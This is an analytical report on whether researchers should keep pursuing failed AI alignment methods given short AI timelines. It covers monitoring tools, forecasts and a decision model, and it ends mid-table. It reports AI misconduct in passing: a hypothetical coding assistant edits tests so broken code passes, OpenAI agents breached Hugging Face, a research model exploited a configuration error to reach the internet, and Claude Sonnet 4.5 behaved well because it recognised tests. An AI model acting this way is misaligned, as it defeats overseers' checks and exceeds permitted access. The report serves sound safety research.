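# Waiting for failed alignment methods to improve when AI timelines are short

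## Failed alignment methods and the promise of a better version

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An alignment method is a technique for doing that, or for checking whether a system already does it. Some methods change how developers train a model. Others leave the model unchanged and inspect its answers or its internal activity, which is the arrays of numbers it computes to produce an answer.

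Many of these methods fail when tested properly. Their proponents often reply that a larger model or an improved version will fix the problem, and they may be right. But improvements take time, and some researchers think AI that can do most skilled office work is only a few years away. If so, a method could eventually work but arrive too late to be useful.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant. When told to fix a program, the assistant sometimes edits the program's tests instead, so that the broken code passes. A research team builds a tool that reads the assistant's internal activity and flags the jobs where this happened. The team claims the tool will flag 90% of these jobs.

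Testers collect 100 clean finished jobs and 100 with tampering that they have confirmed by hand. They set the tool so that it raises a false alarm on at most five of the clean jobs. It flags 60 of the 100 tampered jobs. They then try a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from a model's internal activity. With the same limit on false alarms, the probe flags 80.

A negative result is a test in which a method fails to do what its proponents claimed, or does no better than a simpler method. The invented tool's result is negative in both ways, since its score of 60 is below the claimed 90 and below the probe's 80. Losing to the probe is probably worse, because the probe is the baseline (the simplest existing technique for the same task) and anyone worried about tampering can use it today. Even a score of 80 would have been a negative result unless the tool offered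 something the probe could not, such as a way to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

All this assumes a fair test, in which the tool and the probe learned from the same examples and the team that invented the tool had a proper chance to tune it. If the test was unfair, the remedy is to run it again, which requires no promises about future versions. It is harder to decide what to do when the test was fair and the proponents still want more time. The main real example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people hope to interpret.

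### Two promises

The promised variant is the improved or scaled-up version of a failed method that proponents expect to succeed. Proponents usually have one of two things in mind, and different evidence would count against each.

One promise is "it will work on larger models". The team thinks that its coding assistant was too small, and that a bigger one would represent tampering more distinctly, so that the tool could pick it out. If that is right, the tool's score should climb when the team runs it, unchanged, on three assistants of increasing size. It should also climb faster than the probe's, because a clearer internal signal helps the probe too. Scores of 60, 62 and 61 for the tool, against 80, 85 and 90 for the probe, would be evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, since a proponent can always hold that the improvement starts at some larger size. Proponents therefore have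 to name a size before anyone can refute the promise. "Frontier scale", the size and capability of the most advanced models at a given time, is a poor choice unless a date comes with it, because the frontier keeps moving. Researchers outside the large companies may also have no way to run the test at that scale.

The other promise is that the next variant will fix it. Here the team blames the tool's design and predicts that, after a specific change, the tool will score higher on 200 fresh jobs from the same assistant. The team can test this without waiting for a bigger model, so a claim about any single variant is fairly easy to refute. The general claim that some variant will work is nearly impossible to refute, because the team can propose another variant after each failure. It helps if the team diagnoses the failure first. Suppose it finds that the tool missed tampering spread over several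 files, and predicts that the new version will catch exactly those cases. If the score rises but the tool still misses them, the diagnosis was wrong, and the higher score is weaker evidence that the team understands the problem than it looks.

Proponents can also combine both promises and say that a better variant will work on a larger model. This is often reasonable, but it is hard to test. If the new variant fails on a small model, they can blame the model's size, and if the old version fails on a large model, they can blame the old design. Only testing the new variant on the large model would settle the question, and that experiment is the most expensive and the last to become possible.

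### Time, cost and what to do with the people

Short timelines is the view that AI will likely match or exceed skilled humans at most non-physical work within a few years. Forecasters disagree a good deal about this. The relevant deadline for a new alignment method is the moment after which it would come too late to affect the systems that matter. Nobody knows when that is, so this report uses the median time left, m, which is the number of years by which the deadline is as likely as not to have arrived.

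We compare m with the lead time, L, which is the number of years from now until a method is ready and in use on the most capable models. L is easy to underestimate because it includes the time between showing that a method works and deploying it. If a team needs a year to build its next variant, six months to test it and another year to get a company to run it on its best model, then L is two and a half years, even though the team might publish its successful results a year earlier.

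Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the people, compute and attention that a method takes up. If the four people on the tampering tool could have spent the year extending the linear probe to other kinds of misconduct, the lost probe work is the tool's opportunity cost, whatever their salaries were. Philosophers of science have begun to treat the choice of what to work on in a similar way. *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on which scientific ideas deserve pursuit, asks what the possible gains and costs are, how to allow for risk, and whose perspective the assessment should take. Perspective matters here because a researcher with years of skill invested in one method has different gains and costs to weigh than a funder who can move the money tomorrow.

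Part of the value of continuing work on a failed method is option value, which comes from being able to expand the method later if new evidence favours it. This value doesn't depend on this year's results. An organisation can keep the option open by leaving one or two researchers on the method, then expanding or closing the work based on evidence.

People who argue about whether to "give up" on a method often have different things in mind. Waiting means the researchers keep working on the method while they look for the promised variant, and every month they lose more time they could have spent on other work. Shelving means work stops, but somebody keeps the code, the test results and preferably a note of what would justify starting again. This takes very little effort, but restarting takes longer because whoever reopens the project has to relearn what the original team knew. Abandoning means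 work stops and nobody keeps the means to resume it, so a later revival would start more or less from nothing.

### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers can drop a method that would have worked (mistaken abandonment) or continue with one that never will (mistaken persistence). Both errors are easy to make, because early tests don't reliably show whether a method will work, and a rule that guards against one error tends to make the other more likely.

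In a hypothetical set of 200 alignment methods, 100 would eventually work and 100 never will. The good ones fail each early test half the time, and the hopeless ones fail nine times in ten. An organisation that drops every method at its first failure loses 50 good ones and keeps 10 hopeless ones. If it drops only methods that fail twice, it loses 25 good ones and keeps 19 hopeless ones. With a third chance, it loses about 12 good ones and keeps about 27 hopeless ones. Each extra chance saves some good methods but keeps more hopeless ones, and researchers also spend more time on hopeless methods that the organisation eventually drops.

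The arithmetic treats every test as independent of the last, so it overstates the value of retesting. A second test of the same tool on a similar model will largely repeat the first result. A more discriminating test can reduce both errors together. If good methods failed only one test in ten, the organisation could drop every method at its first failure and lose just 10 of the good ones. But discriminating tests take time to design, and if a method is promised to work on larger models, it may not be possible to run such a test yet.

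### Why the evidence sets no stopping date

It is hard to say how many failed tests are enough to show that a method should be abandoned. That was the main result when philosophers of science argued about the question in the 1960s and 1970s, with theories in physics and chemistry in mind.

Karl Popper asked scientists to specify in advance what would make them give up a position. His colleague Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, thought that the naive version of this view conflated refuting a theory with rejecting it. Suppose that a radio telescope tracks planets around a distant star, and their positions contradict the best theory of gravity. Astronomers relied on a theory of radio optics to calculate those positions. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the theory of gravity or the theory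 of optics. Lakatos also pointed to William Prout's theory that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, which chemists considered refuted but later revived.

The coding example has the same weakness. The testers labelled the jobs by hand, so if they missed some subtle tampering, a few of the tool's "false alarms" were correct.

Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories built around the same core assumptions, instead of one theory at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if its successive theories make novel predictions and at least some of these come true. It is degenerating if the new theories predict nothing new, or if their novel predictions keep failing. This distinction applies only loosely to alignment methods, which are closer to engineering than to physics. The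 tool has to catch tampering, and it matters much less whether the theory behind it is true. Still, the distinction carries over reasonably well to promised variants. A variant is a progressive step if it comes with a diagnosis and recovers the cases the diagnosis identified, but not if it only patches the last failure.

But degenerating programmes sometimes recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that is embarrassing for Lakatos himself. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's collaboration, argued that the programme attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which attributed them to heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large gains in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not account for those gains, and the environmental programme overtook its rival. Anyone who had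 left it on Urbach's advice would have abandoned it mistakenly, on what looked like good grounds.

Lakatos concluded that a scientist may rationally stay with a programme that is losing ground. His friend Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), was quite sympathetic to this tenacity. He argued that the auxiliary sciences needed to test a new theory fairly tend to lag behind it, so a clash with the facts may show only that the theory does not yet fit the rest of science. But he thought Lakatos had no standard at all. What looks like decline may be the start of a long advance, so a rule about declining programmes has practical force only if it includes a time limit. Otherwise nobody knows when to apply it. But any limit is open to the reply, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", which is much the same complaint that Lakatos had made against people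 who reject a theory at its first refutation.

Lakatos answered in *History of Science and its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He held that one may rationally stick with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, so long as one does not "deny its poor public record" or deceive oneself about the risk. But he added that people who do this will mostly have to do so in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. In a footnote he conceded that such verdicts require common sense, can be controversial, and must be open to appeal.

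This is a good rule of honesty, and proponents of an alignment method can follow it with almost no effort, but it seems incomplete as an answer to Feyerabend. A foundation that turns down an application this year has set a deadline, and the applicants can ask for one more year. If foundations act on the appraisals, they will sometimes end a programme that was about to recover, but if nobody acts on them, it is hard to see what the appraisals are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to this dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend, and calls it an open problem for his theory.

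Neither man had to allow for a date after which the right answer would stop being useful. The environmental account of IQ scores could wait thirteen years for Flynn and lose none of its value. An alignment method that needs thirteen years will come too late if the deadline is four years away, even if its proponents are right about the science. Whatever the method's record, the answer to "Why not wait a little longer?" is then that developers will already have built the systems it was meant for. Feyerabend said the standard needed a limit, and short timelines supply one from outside the science.

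## The argument that there is no time to wait

People who want to drop a slow method usually give their reasons in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The deadline may be only a few years away.
2. Researchers would need longer than that to find a repair, test it and get it into use.
3. The same people could do other work that pays off sooner.
4. Work that arrives after the deadline is worth little.

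If all four are true, the researchers should stop waiting for the promised variant. They could still shelve the method at almost no cost.

The method's failure plays a small part in this argument, which would count just as much against a slow method that had passed every test so far. A negative result matters mainly because somebody then has to find a repair before anyone can test or deploy it, and nobody knows how long that will take. A negative result also makes success less likely, but none of the premises is about the chance of success, so even proponents who are certain that their method will eventually work have to answer the argument.

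### How long is left

The AI Futures Project, a small group that regularly publishes predictions about AI, forecast some of the shortest timelines of 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

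Their main reason was a report released five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that its AI development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious gap, because bottlenecks could stop a twofold speed-up from growing much larger.

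The group's forecasts have also moved a lot within the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive version of their August model put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report below 4%, and they have not settled why the model didn't predict it. Their new dates come partly from simple extrapolations, most of which point to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The new forecasts may be right, but a group that has had to revise so much in three months could easily have to revise again,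 in either direction.

Others look at different data and expect slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the fast forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts predict. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released figures of the same quality, whereas METR's report covers only Anthropic. The two sides are therefore measuring different companies and different kinds of work, and both could be right. AI may be improving quickly on tidy tests but slowly at messy research. The messy research probably matters more for the deadline, since an AI that replaces human researchers has to be able to do it. Slower growth would still only push the date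 back, though it is hard to say by how much.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait than the AI Futures Project, but he gives weight to early dates too. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, he puts his own median at 2038. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's view falls between these and the fastest forecasts, and he thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far.

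| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
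| Erdil, cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Part of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting different milestones. The earliest milestone may be the one that matters for an alignment method. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company will use a misaligned AI researcher to build that AI's successors. If that is the main danger, a method has to be in use when the company trains the AI researcher, which could be well before AI takes over office work in general.

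### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks that picking a side in this debate is a mistake, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Many of the forecasters also give wide ranges themselves. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then and a 10% chance of its taking more than about 25 years. Ord's own range is wider, since he is 80% confident that transformative AI will take between 3 and 100 years. Forecasters still disagree, although evidence has led nearly all of them to move their dates earlier. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

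Ord's example of a slow project is writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so he thinks a book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be the best one about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The same reasoning would apply to an alignment method that needs five more years. If working on it is twice as valuable as anything else its researchers could do, a 20% discount is not a reason to stop.

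But Ord also thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work is worth more if people do it soon. In some cases, he thinks this matters more than the risk of being late. He also recommends hedging against early dates by giving them somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks researchers who already work on AI risk may have overdone this, but admits that he can't see everything they are working on.

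The 20% discount also depends on Ord's forecast, which he published about eight months before METR's report. Someone who accepts the November figures from Lifland and colleagues would take 35–65% off the value of a project that needs only a little over a year. Informed people still disagree after the report, so a wide range of dates is still reasonable, but a one-in-five chance may now be too low for the next five years.

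The AI Futures Project puts the median time left (m) at about one year, and Ord puts it at about twelve. The hypothetical tampering tool from the previous section had a lead time (L) of two and a half years, so it would arrive too late on the first view and well before the deadline on the second. Even Ord gives a substantial chance that the deadline is only a few years off, but that possibility alone doesn't show that the team should stop. A one-in-five chance that the tool will be late is a reason to value it a fifth less, and whether that is enough reason to stop depends on what else the team could do.

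### Whether the pauses of 2026 buy time

AI developers can push the deadline back by slowing down, and in 2026 two of them did so briefly. After its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Separately from the pauses, OpenAI has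 written that its higher security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that he wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than Anthropic had at the time. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

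A six-week delay is very little for a team whose repair is more than two years away. A delay at one company postpones the deadline only if that company would have been the first to reach it, or if its rivals also slow down. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time, although the company may extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

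The staff changes may matter more than the six weeks. Dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety-related teams, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees are following them. These moves could shorten the lead time of whichever methods those teams work on, though they don't directly change the deadline.

A much bigger slowdown is possible. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that there won't be one, but Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei wants American federal law to bind all developers, because he doubts voluntary measures will be enough. If either proposal succeeded, it could add years, and some methods that look too slow today would be ready in time. It would be reckless to count on that. But thezvi sensibly asks that any plan hold up if the crucial events come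 in 2027 and have a fallback if they come later. A research programme made up entirely of slow repairs would not hold up in 2027, and dropping every slow method would probably leave no fallback for later.

### How long a repair takes

Nobody can measure in advance how long it would take to fix a failed alignment method. The closest evidence is how long successful techniques took to get from an early paper into use on leading models.

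| Technique | Early paper | Use on a leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2022, in OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT | About 5 years |
| Linear probes | 2016 | By early 2026, to detect misuse of Google's Gemini | About 9 years |
| Activation steering | 2022 | 2025, in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3 years |
| Constitutional classifiers | 2025 | 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Months |

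The starting years are debatable, because most of the techniques built on earlier ones. The techniques also serve different purposes. Constitutional classifiers and the Gemini probes mainly guard against misuse, which is not alignment in the strict sense.

Even so, a range from a few months to nine years is too wide to show that repairs in general take longer than the time left. Some of the differences have fairly obvious causes. In learning from human preferences, developers train a model on people's choices between its outputs. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and several years passed before there were language models worth training with it. Constitutional classifiers are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic trains them with the help of a written list of rules. They work alongside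 the model, so Anthropic could add them without redesigning it. Anthropic had also invented them, so nobody had to persuade another company to adopt them.

A more serious bias in the table is that every technique in it succeeded. Methods that failed and never recovered have no second date, so the table leaves them out. Including them, if that were possible, would make the typical wait for a promised variant look much longer, and some of the waits would never end. On the other hand, a team repairing a method already has its code, its test data and people who know how to use them. A repair that a developer can add to a finished model might take months. Several years seems more likely if the repair changes how the developer trains the model, or comes from an outside group that has to persuade the developer to adopt it.

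### Whether more people could shorten the wait

Amodei has accepted something close to the first two premises and drawn the opposite conclusion. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hoped that studying what goes on inside AI models would lead to the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI. He bet strongly that this would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such systems would exist years before there was a reliable way to diagnose their problems.

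Amodei asked for many more researchers to work on interpretability, rather than telling them to work on something else. He said that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also argued that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. In his view, people can change both how long interpretability takes to mature and the deadline it has to meet.

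With 2027 a few weeks away, there is little sign that the target is close. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that grand goals such as near-complete reverse-engineering of a model still felt far out of reach. But detecting most problems might not require that much understanding, and the post describes a success at Anthropic. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had dropped to 0%. Researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and was behaving well for that reason. When they subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

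This was useful, and it was done on a leading model before its release. But the researchers had only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate could be higher. They also knew what they were looking for, whereas a tool that reliably detects most problems would have to find ones that nobody suspects.

More staff would shorten some parts of the lead time more than others. On the tampering tool, extra researchers could build several variants at once and might save much of the year planned for that. They could do much less to shorten the year it takes to get a company to use the result, unless the company hired them. If the promise is that the method will work on larger models, hiring can't help until somebody trains one. AI systems that do research might speed up the work further, but that depends on when they arrive and whether people can trust them.

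Hiring also has an opportunity cost if the new staff come from other alignment projects. But Amodei also directed his appeal to academics, neuroscientists and rival companies, and a neuroscientist who joins an interpretability team takes nothing away from other alignment work. So short timelines can be a reason to expand a slow method, provided the extra people would not otherwise have worked on alignment and can speed up the slow steps.

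### What the same people could do instead

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan around work that could be ready soon. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say that they are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at the level of skilled humans or above.) They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put in place quickly if necessary. They concentrate on measures that fit easily into how developers build models today, such as monitoring a model's outputs and using AI systems to help people judge work that they could not judge alone.

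They acknowledge that some approaches might offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, while more empirical ones will be ready sooner but be imperfect. They call their focus appropriate for the main safety approach of a leading AI developer. They add that it is also worth investing in research that pays off over longer periods, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), the science of deep learning and formal methods. Their plan also includes interpretability, even though they say it is still at an early stage and needs significant investment in basic science.

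This is close to the third premise, but it applies to an organisation rather than the whole field. A company that may have to secure a powerful model in 2030 needs a method it can use by then, but a university group has no model to secure. If every researcher worked only on methods that would be ready by 2030, nobody would do the slow work that Shah and colleagues still want somebody to fund.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has applied similar reasoning to its own choice of projects. It moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems whose solutions it can test on current models. In its post explaining the change, the team says it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it especially values work that would pay off in that window, and it considers futures in which AGI arrives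 that soon the most important to influence.

The team also had a reason to change direction that doesn't depend on timelines. Even if AGI were 20 years away, it would still want frequent tests on concrete tasks, because it thinks research progresses faster that way and researchers otherwise fool themselves easily. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and came to believe it would have learned more by testing them on such tasks than by improving measures of how well they reconstructed a model's activity. Someone who rejects short timelines could therefore still accept most of the team's advice, and the team's change of direction is weaker evidence for the argument about time than it might look.

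The third premise also requires that people can switch. The team says they can, because the skills and tools of interpretability researchers have transferred well to other safety problems. One of its main examples is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where the key result was a practical fix that researchers needed experience of manipulating a model's internal activity to produce. The method was very simple. The researchers derived the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, into which the field had put far more effort, did no better.

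But the audit also supports the other side. The researchers could do it quickly because they and others had spent years learning to work with the inside of models, often on projects with no immediate use. If everyone had always chosen the work that would be useful soonest, those skills might not have existed. An organisation that expects the deadline within a year can ignore this because it will be using existing skills, but one that expects it in ten or fifteen years has to consider how new skills will be developed.

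The team also doesn't want everyone to leave the slow work. It says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment, and it calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. Its claim is about the marginal researcher, the next person who has to choose a project, so it is much more modest than "stop waiting" and easier to defend. The tenth researcher on a failed method might have good reason to leave even if the first does not.

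When current models offer only very poor ways to test an idea, the team thinks it is usually best to shelve the idea, in the previous section's sense, and return to it when more capable models exist.

### What late work is worth

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the argument further than either team at Google DeepMind. It is one of the oldest organisations in the field, and for most of its history it did technical research on how to build AI much smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. In a strategy update in early 2024, its chief executive wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He had become more doubtful that technical alignment work would have time to produce results unless policy gave it more. In a later update, MIRI said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent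 disaster".

MIRI thought time was short because of how much work it estimated was left, not because it expected AGI within months. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers gave dates for AGI, with a median of nine years away and a mean of 14.6. MIRI had also begun to scale back its research in late 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nine years is a short time for someone who thinks alignment is decades from a solution, and a better forecast for AI would change little, but it is ample for someone whose repair needs eighteen months.

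MIRI's alternative also differed from Google DeepMind's. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it turned to persuading policymakers and the public rather than to faster methods. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. People therefore can't cite MIRI in support of dropping one alignment method for another, because its reasoning counts against nearly all of them, including the linear probe that beats the tampering tool.

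Not everyone at MIRI agreed. A note in the strategy update argued that research was the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should keep a substantial focus there. The note proposed technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards, and argued that influencing decision-makers at AI companies would probably achieve more than new laws within one to three years. This is an objection to the third premise on grounds of comparative advantage. A mathematician who moves from research to lobbying may be a mediocre lobbyist, even though money can be moved quickly.

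The argument assumes that late work is worth little, which is probably the least examined of its four premises. The premise clearly holds if the first very powerful AI is misaligned and takes control, because a method that arrives a year later is then worth nothing. But many projects produce partial results along the way, and these can be useful before that happens. Amodei says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. A team that never completes its repair may still publish a good test set or a diagnosis that improves the linear probe.

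Some alignment work that is finished after the first powerful AI systems arrive could still be useful. Those systems might be safe enough under close monitoring, and developers would then need better methods for the next ones. Shah and colleagues expect that if superintelligence ever arrives, earlier AI systems will do much of the work of aligning it. Those earlier systems might be able to use a method that humans had left half-finished. Ord also doesn't go as far as calling late work worthless; he says that plans which reach fruition after transformative AI are likely to be significantly disrupted.

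MIRI might also succeed in bringing about an international halt. AI development would then pause while alignment research continued, and the slow methods that MIRI now expects to arrive too late would benefit most. MIRI's own plan would allow for this, since MIRI kept a smaller portfolio of alignment research. If everyone had abandoned the slow methods by then, researchers would have to spend the first part of the halt relearning them.

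## How to calculate the cost of waiting

A team whose method has failed has to weigh how likely the promised variant is to work, how long it will take, and what the same people could do instead. Simple arithmetic can combine these estimates, but most of them are guesses, so the result won't settle a real case. The calculation is still useful for finding which guesses matter most, and these often aren't the forecasts about AI.

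### The chance of being ready in time

Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving in every year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. If the median time left, m, is three years, there is a 50% chance that the deadline is still ahead after three years. After six years the chance is half of that, or 25%, and after nine years it is 12.5%. It halves every m years. A method with a lead time of L years has to get through L/m halvings, so the chance that it is ready in time is

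2^(−L/m)

The same formula follows from a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance that the deadline hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−λt). This is one half when t = m, by the definition of m, so λ = ln 2 / m. Substituting this value of λ and setting t = L gives 2^(−L/m). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same relation between hazard and probability to an AI catastrophe, but with a hazard rate that changes as AI becomes more capable and safety research accumulates.

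### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, ten researchers have a method that failed a fair test. They can spend three years on a promised variant (L = 3), which has a 10% chance of working and is worth 100 units if it works in time. Or they can do other alignment work that is worth 8 units and produces results after 1.5 years on average. A unit can be any measure of how much the work improves safety, as long as both options use the same one.

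Without a deadline, waiting for the variant would be worth 10% of 100, or 10 units, compared with 8 for the alternative. With a deadline, each option is worth that value times the chance that its results arrive in time. At m = 3, waiting is worth 10 × 2^(−3/3) = 5.0 units and the alternative is worth 8 × 2^(−1.5/3) = 5.7.

| Median time left (m) | Chance the variant is ready in time | Value of waiting | Value of the alternative |
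|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 25% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 50% | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 years | 59% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 5 years | 66% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 years | 81% | 8.1 | 7.2 |

The options are equal when 10 × 2^(−3/m) = 8 × 2^(−1.5/m). Rearranging gives 2^(1.5/m) = 1.25, so the break-even value of m is 1.5 / log₂(1.25), or about 4.7 years. This treats all the alternative's results as arriving at 1.5 years. If they arrived evenly over the three years, the break-even would be 4.8 years.

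A simpler calculation gives the same answer. The variant takes 18 months longer than the alternative, and the alternative is worth 80% as much. Waiting is therefore better only if the deadline, having not arrived by the time the alternative would be finished, has at least an 80% chance of not arriving in the next 18 months. This is true whether or not the yearly chance is constant, so researchers who distrust the formula can estimate that probability directly.

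Someone who starts from m = 3 nearly reaches the break-even with one extra year and just passes it with a second. But it matters how they gain the time. If governments halted AI development for a year starting today, while alignment research continued, both options would become 26% more valuable and the alternative would still win, by 7.1 to 6.3. If the halt came between the alternative's results and the variant's, only the variant would benefit, and waiting would win by 6.3 to 5.7. A pause that starts now therefore does less to favor waiting than an equally long pause in two years.

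### Where a constant yearly chance goes wrong

Few forecasters believe the yearly chance is constant. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord discusses, has a median of about four years, with a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put those two chances at 16% and about 1%. The formula makes a very early deadline too likely and a very late one far too unlikely. Over a few years, though, the error is fairly small. Ord gives a five-year project an 80% chance of arriving in time. With his median of about twelve years, the formula gives 75%.

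If the yearly chance of the deadline arriving rises over time, slow work does worse than the formula suggests. Suppose someone is sure the deadline won't arrive in the first 18 months, then expects a 30% chance of it in every 18 months after that. Their median is about 4.4 years, and for that median the formula gives the two options almost equal value. But the alternative would certainly be ready in time and be worth the full 8 units, while waiting would be worth only 7.

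The formula also gives late work no value. If results that missed the deadline kept a quarter of their value, the options would be equal at m = 3 instead of 4.7. That assumption is quite plausible if the first powerful AI systems are safe enough for alignment research to continue.

On the other hand, the calculation counts a result in full even if it arrives the day before the deadline. Earlier results should be worth more, because they protect more of the systems that developers build in the meantime. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of every later hazard, so doing that research earlier reduces more of the total. Gan (2026) uses a related model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and finds that when safety research takes computing power from customers, it should generally take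 a larger share early on. Both models rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction seems right and favours the alternative.

### Guesses that matter more than the date

The 10% chance of success and the 8 units are just as uncertain as m, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The table shows how long the median time left must be before waiting is better.

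| Chance that the variant works | Alternative worth 4 units | Alternative worth 8 units | Alternative worth 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 years | Never | Never |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 4.7 years | Never |
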